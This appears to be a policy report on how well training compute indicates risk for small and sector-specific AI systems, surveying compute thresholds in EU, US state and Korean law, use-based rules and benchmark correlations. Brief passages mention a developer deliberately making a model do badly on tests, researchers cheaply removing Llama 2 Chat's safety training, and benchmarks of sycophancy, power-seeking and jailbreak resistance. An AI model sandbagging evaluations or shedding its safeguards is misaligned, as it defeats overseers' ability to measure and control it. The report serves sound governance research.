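# Training compute as an indicator of risk for smaller and sector-specific AI systems

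## What training compute is and which rules count it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Engineers use it to plan how many chips a project needs and for how long. Since 2023, lawmakers have used it too. The European Union, California, New York and South Korea have adopted rules that give developers extra duties when training a model takes more than a fixed number of operations, called a compute threshold. The United States government also had such a rule for about fifteen months.

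*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) sets out the reasoning behind the thresholds. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more damage in the wrong hands, and people rely on them more heavily, so their failures do more harm. Regulators therefore use compute, which is easy to measure, as a proxy for risk, which is hard to measure. Heim and Koessler think compute is the best first filter available for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other firms' products. They also call it imperfect and accept that some models trained with little compute could present significant risks, which they would leave partly to other kinds of regulation.

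Lawmakers designed the filter mainly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Much of the AI in hospitals, banks and laboratories is far smaller. Sector-specific systems are built or deployed for one field, and they include scores that rank patients by their risk of sepsis, models that help decide who gets a loan, trading algorithms and programs that design proteins. Such a system can do serious harm even if its training compute is far below a threshold. How much a regulator could learn about it from a count of operations depends partly on which operations are counted.

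### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s, which is easily confused with FLOP, is the number of these operations a chip can perform each second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s. Running at that speed for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

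Developers can estimate the total from the hardware or from the design of the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out both methods. The hardware method multiplies four things:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is training compute, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the share of that peak which the chips actually reach. The other method multiplies the number of passes that the model makes over its training examples by the number of operations in each pass. For large language models of the standard design it reduces to a rule of thumb:

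C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the estimate 6PD, P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model reads. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which adds four.

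The financial data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a language model, on financial documents and general text. The model is a good test case because its developers published the inputs. The paper *BloombergGPT* (2023) reports that it has 50.6 billion parameters and was trained on 569 billion tokens. The rule of thumb gives 6 × 50.6 × 10^9 × 569 × 10^9, or about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

The developers' own total is higher, at 2.36 × 10^23. The hardware method gives the same figure, based on 512 A100 chips averaging 102 trillion FLOP/s each (a third of their rated speed) over 139,200 training steps of 32.5 seconds. Most of the gap comes from activation checkpointing, a memory-saving technique in which the program discards intermediate results and recomputes them when needed. The developers estimate that this adds about a third to the computation, which would raise 1.73 × 10^23 to 2.30 × 10^23.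 The rule of thumb also leaves out the comparison of each token with the tokens before it, which is about the size of the remaining few per cent.

Two people can therefore count the same training run in good faith and get totals that differ by more than a third. The difference rarely matters for a model at this scale, because the legal thresholds are factors of ten or a hundred apart, but it can determine whether a rule applies to a model close to a threshold. The European Commission settles this point by letting developers leave out recomputation, and it accepts any method whose result the developer believes is accurate to within 30%.

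### What belongs in the total

It is harder to decide which work before and after the main training run should count. Under the EU's AI Act, the cumulative total includes all compute meant to improve the model's capabilities before release, including compute for fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and for generating synthetic training data. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Developers may leave out evaluations, failed experiments, and the compute used to train any larger "parent" model whose abilities they distil into a smaller one. Excluding parent models matters for small systems because much of a small model's ability can come from a training run that isn't counted in its total.

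Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, because scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict how a model's error falls as compute grows, apply to that run and much less to later tuning. They also found that fine-tuning usually uses about 1% as much compute as the main run, and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. Those percentages date from 2024, and some developers have since used far more compute on reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. But by their own account, post-training, the tuning that follows the main run, can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, so a step that adds little to the compute count can change a model a great deal.

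Many companies build sector-specific products by further training an existing model. Suppose a medical software company trains a freely available language model with 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens of clinical notes. By the rule of thumb, the company uses about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, while the original developer may have used ten thousand times as much. Whether the product counts as a small model or a large one depends on whether a regulator includes the original developer's compute.

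The table below compares the training compute of several systems with the legal thresholds, which are in bold. The hospital score, the scan classifier and the frontier run are worked examples with invented but ordinary inputs.

| Training compute (FLOP) | System or legal line | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^9 | Hospital risk score fitted by regression | 50 predictors, 100,000 patients, 100 passes over the data |
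| 10^17 | Classifier for medical scans | A standard image network (ResNet-50), 100,000 scans, 50 passes |
| At most 3.7 × 10^20 | RoseTTAFold, which predicts protein structures | Upper estimate |
| **10^23** | **European Commission's indicative line for general-purpose models** | |
| 1.7 × 10^23 | BloombergGPT | Rule of thumb; 2.36 × 10^23 by its developers' count |
| 1.1 × 10^24 | ESM3, which generates proteins | Developers' figure, rounded |
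| **10^25** | **EU presumption of systemic risk** | |
| **10^26** | **California, New York, South Korea; the revoked US order** | |
| 4 × 10^26 or more | A current frontier model | 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at half their peak speed |

An ordinary laptop can fit the risk score in about a second. The scan classifier needs a better but still modest machine, and its total is only about 3 × 10^18 operations, even including the general training on everyday photographs that such networks usually receive first. The frontier row is illustrative because leading developers seldom publish their training compute.

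Sector-specific systems are not always small, though, and BloombergGPT and ESM3 both passed 10^23 FLOP. The number of parameters is also not a safe substitute for compute. Among the anonymous models that the Commission examined when it set its threshold of 10^23 FLOP, one with 3.8 billion parameters used 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while another with 600 million used 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The smaller model used more compute because its developer had trained it on eleven times as much text.

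### The rules that use compute

| Rule | Line | What counts | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP | Cumulative compute, including fine-tuning and private synthetic data | Notify the Commission within two weeks; evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| European Commission guidelines, general-purpose models | More than 10^23 FLOP, and the model generates language, or images or video from text | Compute that directly updates the parameters | Keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content |
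| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked January 2025) | More than 10^26 operations | Operations used in training | Notify the government, report on the security of the model, share the results of adversarial tests |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | More than 10^26 operations | The original run plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Publish a transparency report; report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
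| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | More than 10^26 operations | Operations used in training | Publish a transparency report; report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| South Korea AI Basic Act (in force since January 2026) | At least 10^26 FLOP | Cumulative training compute, with further risk-based criteria in a draft notice | Plan for and manage risks, protect users over the system's life, report to the ministry |

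The January 2025 order that ended the American rule also ended a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. No other rule in the table had a separate threshold for a particular field.

The EU uses the two compute thresholds for different purposes. Training compute above 10^23 suggests that a model is general-purpose. The Commission chose this value because it is typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. Compute above 10^25 creates a presumption that the model is among the most advanced and therefore poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The developer can contest this with evidence of the model's capabilities, such as benchmark results, but the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason for exemption. The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk if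 its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Developers have had to comply since 2 August 2025, but have until 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, put the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. By spring 2026 the 10^25 threshold already looked dated to some, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to cross it within months.

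The American state laws reserve their heaviest duties for companies with high revenue, so company size now serves as a second proxy for risk alongside training compute. In California, a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and has more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk (statute text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). The law defines this mainly as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes a billion dollars of damage. New York first identified large developers by compute, then replaced that test with one based on revenue (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

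The decree that accompanies South Korea's AI Basic Act sets the training-compute threshold at 10^26, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), which cites the science ministry's notice of the decree. Both the Act and the decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The law firm Baker Botts adds that a draft safety notice combines the threshold with risk-based criteria, so compute alone may not determine whether a Korean duty applies.

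Most sector-specific systems are too small for these rules to cover, and many would be exempt at any size because the rules also require generality. California's definition of a frontier model covers only models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, and the amended New York text published by the New York State Senate has the same three conditions. The Commission gives the examples of a weather model, a chess program and a speech transcriber, each trained with 10^24 FLOP, which fall outside the rules for general-purpose models if they can do only their one job. ESM3 also fails the Commission's test, because it generates proteins and the indicative criterion requires language, images or video. BloombergGPT would probably pass, because it generates text, about half of its training material was general, and its developers tested it on general reasoning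 and knowledge as well as finance.

These rules also mostly don't cover firms that build on someone else's model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reads the New York law as excluding companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models. On that reading, the maker of a hospital chatbot that runs on another company's frontier model would have no duties under the law, regardless of what the chatbot told patients.

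California's legislators knowingly left out smaller models. In the statute's opening findings, they wrote that they wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but that these companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk, and additional legislation may be needed". The state's technology department must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but must keep them focused on the frontier.

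Two reporting duties also depend on calculations of training compute. Both require a company to inform an authority without being asked. The EU requires notification within two weeks when a company crosses the compute threshold, and California requires a report within 15 days when an incident occurs.

Chip tracking means recording or verifying who holds AI chips and where the chips are. It measures capacity in FLOP/s, so it can show how much training a holder could have done, but not, by itself, what the chips were used to train.

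### Classification by use

In the same Act, the EU regulates most sector-specific systems through use-based classification, which assigns duties according to what a system is for and what happens if it fails. Providers of systems classified as high-risk in this way must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep records, arrange for human oversight and reach suitable levels of accuracy. The test for high risk does not refer to FLOP, so the scan classifier in the table could qualify with 10^17 operations, and the weather model with 10^24 might not. There is some dispute over whether a plain regression, at the bottom of the compute scale, counts as an AI system at all.

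The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) describes two ways a system can become high-risk. The first is to have a use listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes assessing a person's creditworthiness and uses in employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The second is to be a product covered by the product safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must check the product before sale. Many medical devices meet that condition, but simpler devices that manufacturers may certify themselves do not.

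LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reported a proposal in December 2025 to move medical devices to a part of Annex I where the Act's requirements apply less directly. In May 2026, negotiators agreed on a package of amendments that moved machinery to that part of Annex I, but Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* concluded that medical devices remain fully within the high-risk rules.

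The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include credit scoring. For medical devices and other products under Annex I, the rules apply from 2 August 2028. The legislators blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Until December 2027, a European bank can run a credit model without meeting any of the Act's high-risk requirements, although banking and data protection law still apply. Systems already in service when the rules begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

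South Korea also has both kinds of rule in one statute. *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes safety requirements for frontier models and broader duties for "high-impact" systems in sensitive fields. According to Cooley, operators of high-impact systems must have a plan to protect users, provide for human intervention and document their actions. They must also try to assess the effect on fundamental rights.

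A list of uses also has gaps, because it covers only the uses its drafters thought to include. Annex III, the EU's list of high-risk uses, includes credit scoring but leaves out software that detects financial fraud. It does not mention trading algorithms or tools for designing proteins or other biological material. A small biological design model such as RoseTTAFold is therefore not on the list, and it is also below all of the EU's compute thresholds.

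## When compute should predict harm, in theory

Regulators who use a compute threshold rely on a chain of causes. More computation lowers a model's error in training, and lower error makes the model more capable. Some capabilities are hazards, meaning they could do damage if someone misused or wrongly trusted them. Whether a hazard leads to harm depends on exposure, which is how many people or decisions the system affects and how directly. Compute can predict harm only if every link in this chain holds at least roughly, and the links hold much better for some kinds of AI than for others.

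Heim and Koessler describe a similar chain and call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" because none of its links is a perfect correlation.

### From operations to harm

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the right answers during training. Loss usually falls smoothly as compute grows. But a developer with cleaner data or a better design can reach the same loss with less compute, so compute ranks two models correctly only if their developers used similar methods and data. Developers can also waste compute. For example, training a network on the same 100,000 scans for another thousand rounds uses more compute but may not improve the network.

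Loss is an average over everything a model predicts, whereas a capability is success at a particular task, so loss can improve without a given capability improving. Heim and Koessler cite tasks on which larger models did worse, although further scaling reversed the decline on some of them. They also mention sudden jumps in ability. Some of these may come from the scoring, because a test that gives no credit for a nearly right answer can show a jump when the model has improved steadily. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, reviews much of the same research and is more pessimistic. She reports that the ability to write code has improved fairly predictably over a ten-billion-fold range of compute, but that other abilities scale far more erratically, and that researchers often fit scaling curves to fewer than 100 models.

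A capability is hazardous if it helps someone cause damage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a model that helps scientists develop medicines and might also help terrorists develop toxins. General-purpose models learn many such skills at once. A network that only reads chest scans is almost useless to a criminal, however well it reads them. Developers can also weaken the link between capability and harm by training a model to refuse harmful requests. As Hooker points out, two models trained with the same compute can then pose very different risks.

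The last step, from hazard to harm, depends largely on things outside the model. For misuse, Koessler and colleagues list the number, ability and willingness of malicious actors, and how well society has prepared. For a hospital tool, these things include how many patients it scores and whether a doctor checks the result. Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, compare large pickup trucks that careful drivers take through a city at 10 miles an hour with small cars that inexperienced teenagers drive at 90. Most people would rather encounter the trucks, even though the trucks are more powerful.

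Each imperfect link between compute and harm weakens the prediction, so a series of fairly strong links can still produce a weak one. If the relationships are roughly linear and the disturbances at each link are independent, the overall correlation is the product of the separate ones. For illustration, if each of four links (compute to loss, loss to capability, capability to hazard, and hazard to harm) had a correlation of 0.8, the overall correlation would be 0.8^4, or about 0.41, and compute would account for only about 17% of the variation in harm.

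### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is only loosely linked to harm, but they still defend it because they would use it only to decide which models deserve a closer look. For that purpose, a regulator needs a measure that is available early. Developers can estimate compute from their plans before training begins, but they can't get test results until the model is finished or count users until it is released. A cloud company can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data. A developer could deliberately make a model do badly on a test, but it can't easily cut compute without making the model worse.

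Compute also tracks the cost of training. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, so a high threshold leaves out universities and start-ups. Because compute is a crude measure, they would keep the automatic duties fairly light (mainly notification, testing and some precautions) and base any further duties on the test results. They compare this approach with the EU rule that online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users must assess their systemic risks.

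*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". It adds that courts might use compute as an indicator of whether a harm was foreseeable. That reasoning would go wrong with small systems, because a hospital can foresee that an inaccurate sepsis score will hurt patients, however little compute went into it.

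Without a filter, regulators would have to test every model for dangerous capabilities. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that this would crush many start-ups and waste thousands of tests on harmless models. It focuses on "anticipated" risks, such as serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, which its author expects to appear first in the models trained with the most compute. The article concedes that compute thresholds are poorly suited to problems such as racial bias and non-consensual sexual images.

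*The Closing Window* (2026) states two conditions for training thresholds to work: advanced models must need large, monitored groups of chips, and any model that someone can train below the threshold must remain non-dangerous. The second condition matters most for sector-specific systems.

Heim and Koessler's comparison of possible measures also gives a reason to treat these systems differently from general-purpose models. They rate the correlation with risk as medium for training compute, and as high for some risks and low for others for both the number of users and the type of application. They prefer compute partly because nobody can list in advance all the uses of a general-purpose model. A company that builds a sepsis score knows from the start that hospitals will use it on patients, so this objection to classifying by application mostly doesn't apply.

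Heim and Koessler also doubt that particular fields should have separate thresholds. They think a threshold makes sense in a field only if risk there rises strongly with compute, which they would judge mainly by whether scaling laws apply, and if it covers few enough organisations for a regulator to supervise. In biology, their example, specialised tools need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to catch them would cover many developers. The capabilities of these tools also depend much more on data quality. Heim and Koessler think a threshold could make sense for large language models trained on biological sequences, such as ESM3, but they found little research on scaling in either kind of model. They don't discuss medicine or finance, but a threshold low enough to cover a risk score that a laptop can fit in a second would clearly include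 too many developers to supervise, since almost anyone could build such a score.

### Objections and replies

Hooker mainly disputes the link between compute and capability. On a public leaderboard for open language models, the best scores among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. She also notes that Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) repeats the argument for policymakers. Cohere sells language models to businesses, and Hooker led its research arm at the time.

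This evidence is weaker than it looks because it relies on parameter counts, which are a poor guide to compute. It also often compares newer models with older ones, so it mainly shows that methods improve. Heim and Koessler reply that for any given method, less compute still means less capability, and that regulators can adjust a threshold as methods improve. They doubt that tuning that uses little compute after the main training run will raise a small model's capability by several generations.

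*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, which falls every year, from the compute needed to build the year's best model, which keeps rising. A compute threshold can therefore keep identifying the leading models for as long as scaling continues to improve them. This is useful if the danger lies in being ahead of everyone else, but not if a fixed level of capability is dangerous in itself, because developers will eventually be able to reach that level with less compute than any fixed threshold.

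Hooker also objects that one compute threshold can't suit every field, since vision and biology models typically need far less compute than language models. The revoked American order set a lower threshold for models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, but a developer could avoid it by keeping such data below half of the total. Hooker would instead examine the top 5% to 10% of models each year, ranked by an index of several measures and possibly grouped by field. But a regulator would first need those measures for every model, which would require much of the work that a filter is meant to avoid.

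The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds no consensus in the research and sorts the research into three camps: those who favour well-designed compute thresholds, those who reject them, and those who would use compute only alongside closer measures of risk. It puts Hooker among those who reject them, but she would allow compute as one part of her index, and Heim and Koessler would add other measures after using compute as a first filter. The two sides disagree mainly about whether compute alone should decide which models a regulator examines first.

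#### Specialised models that need little compute

Sastry and colleagues, who are among the strongest advocates of regulating through compute, also raise this objection. They point out that a model trained on good data for one task can perform very well with little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, was trained with fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed. They write that if models of this kind could cause serious harm, compute rules might miss that harm or burden harmless work. They conclude that the approach fits best where risk comes from "a small number of hugely compute-intensive general models".

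Modifying a trained model can be even cheaper. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an openly available model from Meta, with $200 and one graphics chip. Using a finished model a few times may also be enough to do damage, and running a model takes far less hardware than training it.

*Small models, big threats* (2026) estimates the compute needed for several harmful campaigns and compares it with the needs of ordinary work, including spam detection, call transcription and object recognition for self-driving cars. Existing limits leave enough compute for several of the campaigns. Lowering those limits enough to block these campaigns would significantly disrupt ordinary business and research, so the number of operations does little to distinguish dangerous projects from harmless ones at this scale. Sastry and colleagues would exclude small-scale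 computing from compute rules and address its dangers through other policies.

#### Compute as a cost

Dean Ball's Hyperdimensional essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* compares compute thresholds with American banking rules that depend on a bank's size. Banks generally want to grow, so they tend to move towards the stricter rules. AI developers, by contrast, already try to cut compute because it is an expense, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

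Heim and Koessler argue that a more efficient method is ordinary progress, and that a developer who cuts compute without one gets a worse model. Leading developers also tend to use the compute they save for larger runs. This argument is weaker for sector-specific companies. A lender that can predict defaults adequately with a cheap model has no reason to pay for an expensive one, even if millions of people depend on the result. The compute it uses depends mainly on how much data it has and how hard the prediction is, and is a very poor indicator of the stakes.

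#### Harm from small systems already in use

van der Geest (2025), in *Bigger Might Not Be Better*, writes that systems with low computing needs were shaping decisions in welfare, policing, immigration, education and employment long before today's large models. Her main case is the Dutch tax agency, which used a fairly simple algorithm to look for benefits fraud. The algorithm took account of dual nationality and income. Families whom it wrongly flagged faced unjust debt collection, and van der Geest links the system to family separations and suicides. Its training compute would have given no warning of any of this.

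Defenders of thresholds don't dispute such cases. Heim and Koessler say that discrimination in hiring, education and public services calls for rules on how organisations apply AI, and that most requirements in a full system of AI law should not depend on compute. On this view, a threshold doesn't fail when it misses the Dutch algorithm, because nobody designed it to catch such systems. This defence is fair if the other rules exist and are enforced. It also implies that low training compute is no evidence of safety. Frazier and Reddie want regulators to look mainly at training data and context, but accept that high compute could trigger closer scrutiny of both.

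### Conditions for a correlation

A simple formula shows what would have to be true for compute to track harm. Let H be the harm that a system is expected to do in a year:

H = N × (m × d + e × s)

N is the number of times people use the system, m is the share of those uses that are malicious, d is the average damage from a malicious use, e is the share of uses in which the system makes a harmful mistake, and s is the average damage from such a mistake. Among other things, the formula leaves out harm from a model that acts against its developer's intentions. Including it would require another term, which would probably grow with capability as d does.

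Training compute doesn't appear in the formula, so it can affect harm only by changing the other quantities. Suppose a regulator compares two systems and one took a thousand times as much compute to train. For that to be a sign of greater harm, several things must be true:

- **Similar algorithms and data.** Otherwise the extra compute may only make up for a worse method, and d and e could be the same for both systems or even favour the smaller one.
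- **General training.** A model that learns from text on every subject may pick up dangerous skills as it improves, which raises d. A credit model learns only about borrowers, and it soon reaches a limit, because no amount of computation can find next year's job losses in this year's application forms.
- **Harm from capability, not error.** The term m × d must be larger than e × s, since compute tends to raise the first and lower the second.
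- **Comparable exposure.** If one system makes ten thousand decisions a year and the other ten million, the difference in N can swamp everything else.

Frontier language models released in the same year meet these conditions fairly well. Their developers use similar methods and broad data, the worst harms people fear come from what the models can do, and many of the models reach very large numbers of people. A sepsis score and a trading algorithm meet none of the conditions. Even two sepsis scores with the same design can differ enormously in exposure, because copying a trained model to another hundred hospitals does not increase its training compute.

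### When more compute means less harm

For most hospital and lending software, malicious use is rare and the damage comes from mistakes, so the formula reduces to roughly H = N × e × s. If more compute reduces errors and nothing else changes, harm per use falls, and compute correlates negatively with harm. A regulator who ranked diagnostic tools by compute might then inspect the most accurate ones first and the least accurate last.

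Total harm can rise even when a system's error rate falls. Suppose a developer uses ten times as much compute to train a diagnostic tool and cuts its rate of harmful mistakes from 4% to 2%. Among 100,000 patients, the number of mistakes falls from 4,000 to 2,000. But if the better results persuade more hospitals to buy the tool and it assesses 300,000 patients, the number rises to 6,000. Some of the new patients might have fared worse without the tool, so more mistakes by the tool need not mean more harm overall. Each mistake may also do more harm, because doctors who have learned to trust a tool check it less often. Heim and Koessler recognise that greater accuracy and robustness reduce the risk of failure in general-purpose models, while wider use and heavier reliance increase the potential harm. In 2024 they thought it impossible to tell which effect was stronger.

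In other cases compute makes little difference either way. Frazier and Reddie describe a model trained mainly on English-language medical literature from North American hospitals but used on records from rural clinics in sub-Saharan Africa. The patients, the language and the available care may all differ from what the model learned, and more training on the same literature would mostly improve its predictions for North America. Extra compute also does little to help when a developer picks the wrong target, such as past arrests as a measure of crime, because the model just learns to reproduce police habits more exactly.

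### An invented example: a good filter that misses most harm

Imagine 10,000 AI systems and a compute threshold that 50 of them exceed. Over some period, 200 of the systems cause serious harm.

| | Cause serious harm | Do not | Total | Share that cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 10 | 40 | 50 | 20% |
| Below the threshold | 190 | 9,760 | 9,950 | 1.9% |
| All systems | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 | 2% |

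One in five systems above the threshold is harmful, compared with about one in 52 below it, so a system above the threshold is about ten times as likely to cause serious harm. The threshold works very well for deciding which systems to inspect first, but it misses 190 of the 200 harmful systems, or 95%.

Both results are possible because there are so many more systems below the threshold than above it. The number above it is plausible because *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a median projection of 81 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and 165 above 10^25. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful systems, but only slowly. If the harmful systems below it are evenly spread, a regulator who wants to catch half of all harmful systems must examine about 4,700 more systems.

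The share of total harm that the threshold covers depends on how bad each harm is. The table counts a discriminatory hiring tool and a model that helps to start an epidemic as one harmful system each. If the average harmful system above the threshold does 19 times as much damage as the average one below it, the two groups do equal damage in total. If it does 100 times as much, the ten systems above the threshold account for 84% of the damage. People who accept every number in the table can therefore still disagree about the threshold. Those who worry mostly about catastrophes may think it covers most of what matters, while those who worry about welfare and hiring decisions may think it misses nearly everything. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers first state the outcome they want and then choose a threshold to suit it, possibly one based on the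 number of users instead of compute.

### An invented example: why the link fades among similar systems

Even if compute and harm are correlated across all AI systems, the correlation may be weak among systems trained with similar amounts of compute. Statisticians call this range restriction. Height helps predict success at basketball in the general population, but it is much less useful among professional players, nearly all of whom are tall.

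Let r be the correlation between compute and harm across all systems, with compute on a logarithmic scale. Let u be the spread of compute (its standard deviation) within the narrower group, divided by the spread across all systems. The correlation within the group, r', is:

r' = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

The formula comes from splitting the variation in harm into two parts. If the total variation across all systems is 1, compute accounts for r² and everything else for 1 − r². Compute varies less in the narrower group, so its part shrinks to r²u². The other part stays the same because hospitals still differ in how many patients they treat and how carefully doctors check the results. The new correlation is the square root of compute's share of the new total.

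Suppose r is 0.7 and the group has 0.3 times the full spread. The top of the fraction is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the bottom is √(0.51 + 0.0441), or about 0.74, so the correlation falls to about 0.28. Compute accounts for 49% of the variation in harm across all systems but only about 8% within the group. With a tenth of the full spread, the correlation would be about 0.10 and the share about 1%.

The calculation assumes that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of harm everywhere, and that other influences on harm vary as much within the group as outside it. The first assumption is generous for sector-specific systems. More compute may reduce their errors, so the true correlation could be zero or negative.

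Range restriction also requires a group whose members use similar amounts of compute, such as sepsis scores from competing companies. It doesn't apply to systems below the frontier as a whole, which run from a regression trained with a few billion operations to language models trained with more than 10^23. If compute predicted harm poorly across that whole range, the cause would have to be differences in method, purpose and exposure.

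## Which risks grow with compute in experiments on language models

Language models are useful for testing whether risk grows with compute, because developers have released many of them in different sizes and researchers can put the same questions to all of them. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) makes an unusually broad comparison of this kind. It mainly examines whether popular tests of AI safety measure anything beyond a model's general ability, and its title refers to presenting ordinary gains in capability as gains in safety. It also correlates most of the tests with training compute, so its results show which risks rise with compute, which fall and which hardly change.

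### Safety tests compared with training compute

Ren and colleagues took 26 chat models, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B. For 21 of them, they could find the training compute or estimate it with the 6PD rule. They ranked these models by compute and by score on each safety test, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 when the rankings match, −1 when one reverses the other, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. They scored every test so that a higher number meant a safer model. A negative correlation therefore means that models trained with more compute tended to do worse.

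| Test | What it measures | Correlation of safety with compute |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | Knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −0.91 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Knowledge relevant to cyberattacks | −0.86 |
| WMDP, chemistry | Knowledge relevant to chemical weapons | −0.83 |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the answer a user seems to want | −0.67 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful or power-seeking choices in text adventure games | −0.32 |
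| Human jailbreaks | Resistance to prompts that people wrote to defeat safety training | −0.15 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Stereotyped guesses when the text gives no answer | −0.18 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Preference for stereotyped sentences | 0.03 |
| Discrim-Eval | Different decisions for people of different age, sex or race | 0.34 |
| AdvGLUE | Coping with typos and misleading rewording | 0.69 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
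| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.83 |

Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, they note that mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82.

Hazardous knowledge has the strongest correlation with compute in the table. This is partly because WMDP tests what a model knows about dangerous subjects, and models trained with more compute know more about almost everything. When the researchers combined twelve tests of reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge into a single capability score, its correlation with compute was 0.965 among base models, which developers have not yet tuned into chat assistants. WMDP doesn't measure whether a model would share its dangerous knowledge with a user, or whether the user could do anything with it.

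The pattern also appears among models below the highest legal thresholds. Llama 3 70B, one of the two strongest models in the published list of scores, took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, below the EU's threshold of 10^25, according to an estimate cited in *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024). But a Spearman correlation uses only the order of the models, so it can't show whether hazardous knowledge rises steadily or jumps at some point, and it doesn't justify choosing one threshold over another.

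The tests on which models improve with compute mostly measure mistakes. Models trained with more compute repeat fewer misconceptions and cope better with misleading wording, which fits the idea that compute reduces harm from error. Sycophancy is an exception, and it matters for sector-specific products built on language models because a doctor who hints at a diagnosis, or an investor who hints at a trade, may get agreement when they need a second opinion. Scores on ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise moral considerations, rise steeply with compute, but behaviour in the MACHIAVELLI games does not improve and may get slightly worse.

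#### Bias and resistance to jailbreaks

Bias and jailbreak resistance are only weakly correlated with compute in these results, but the evidence is limited. With only 21 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.15 on human-written jailbreaks runs from roughly −0.55 to 0.3, so there could easily be a moderate relationship. Several of the models also come from the same developers and share data and methods, so the study has fewer independent cases than models. Two automated methods of writing jailbreaks gave similar correlations, −0.09 and −0.23, which makes it less likely that larger models were much safer against this kind of attack. However, all three figures come from the same models, so they are not independent evidence.

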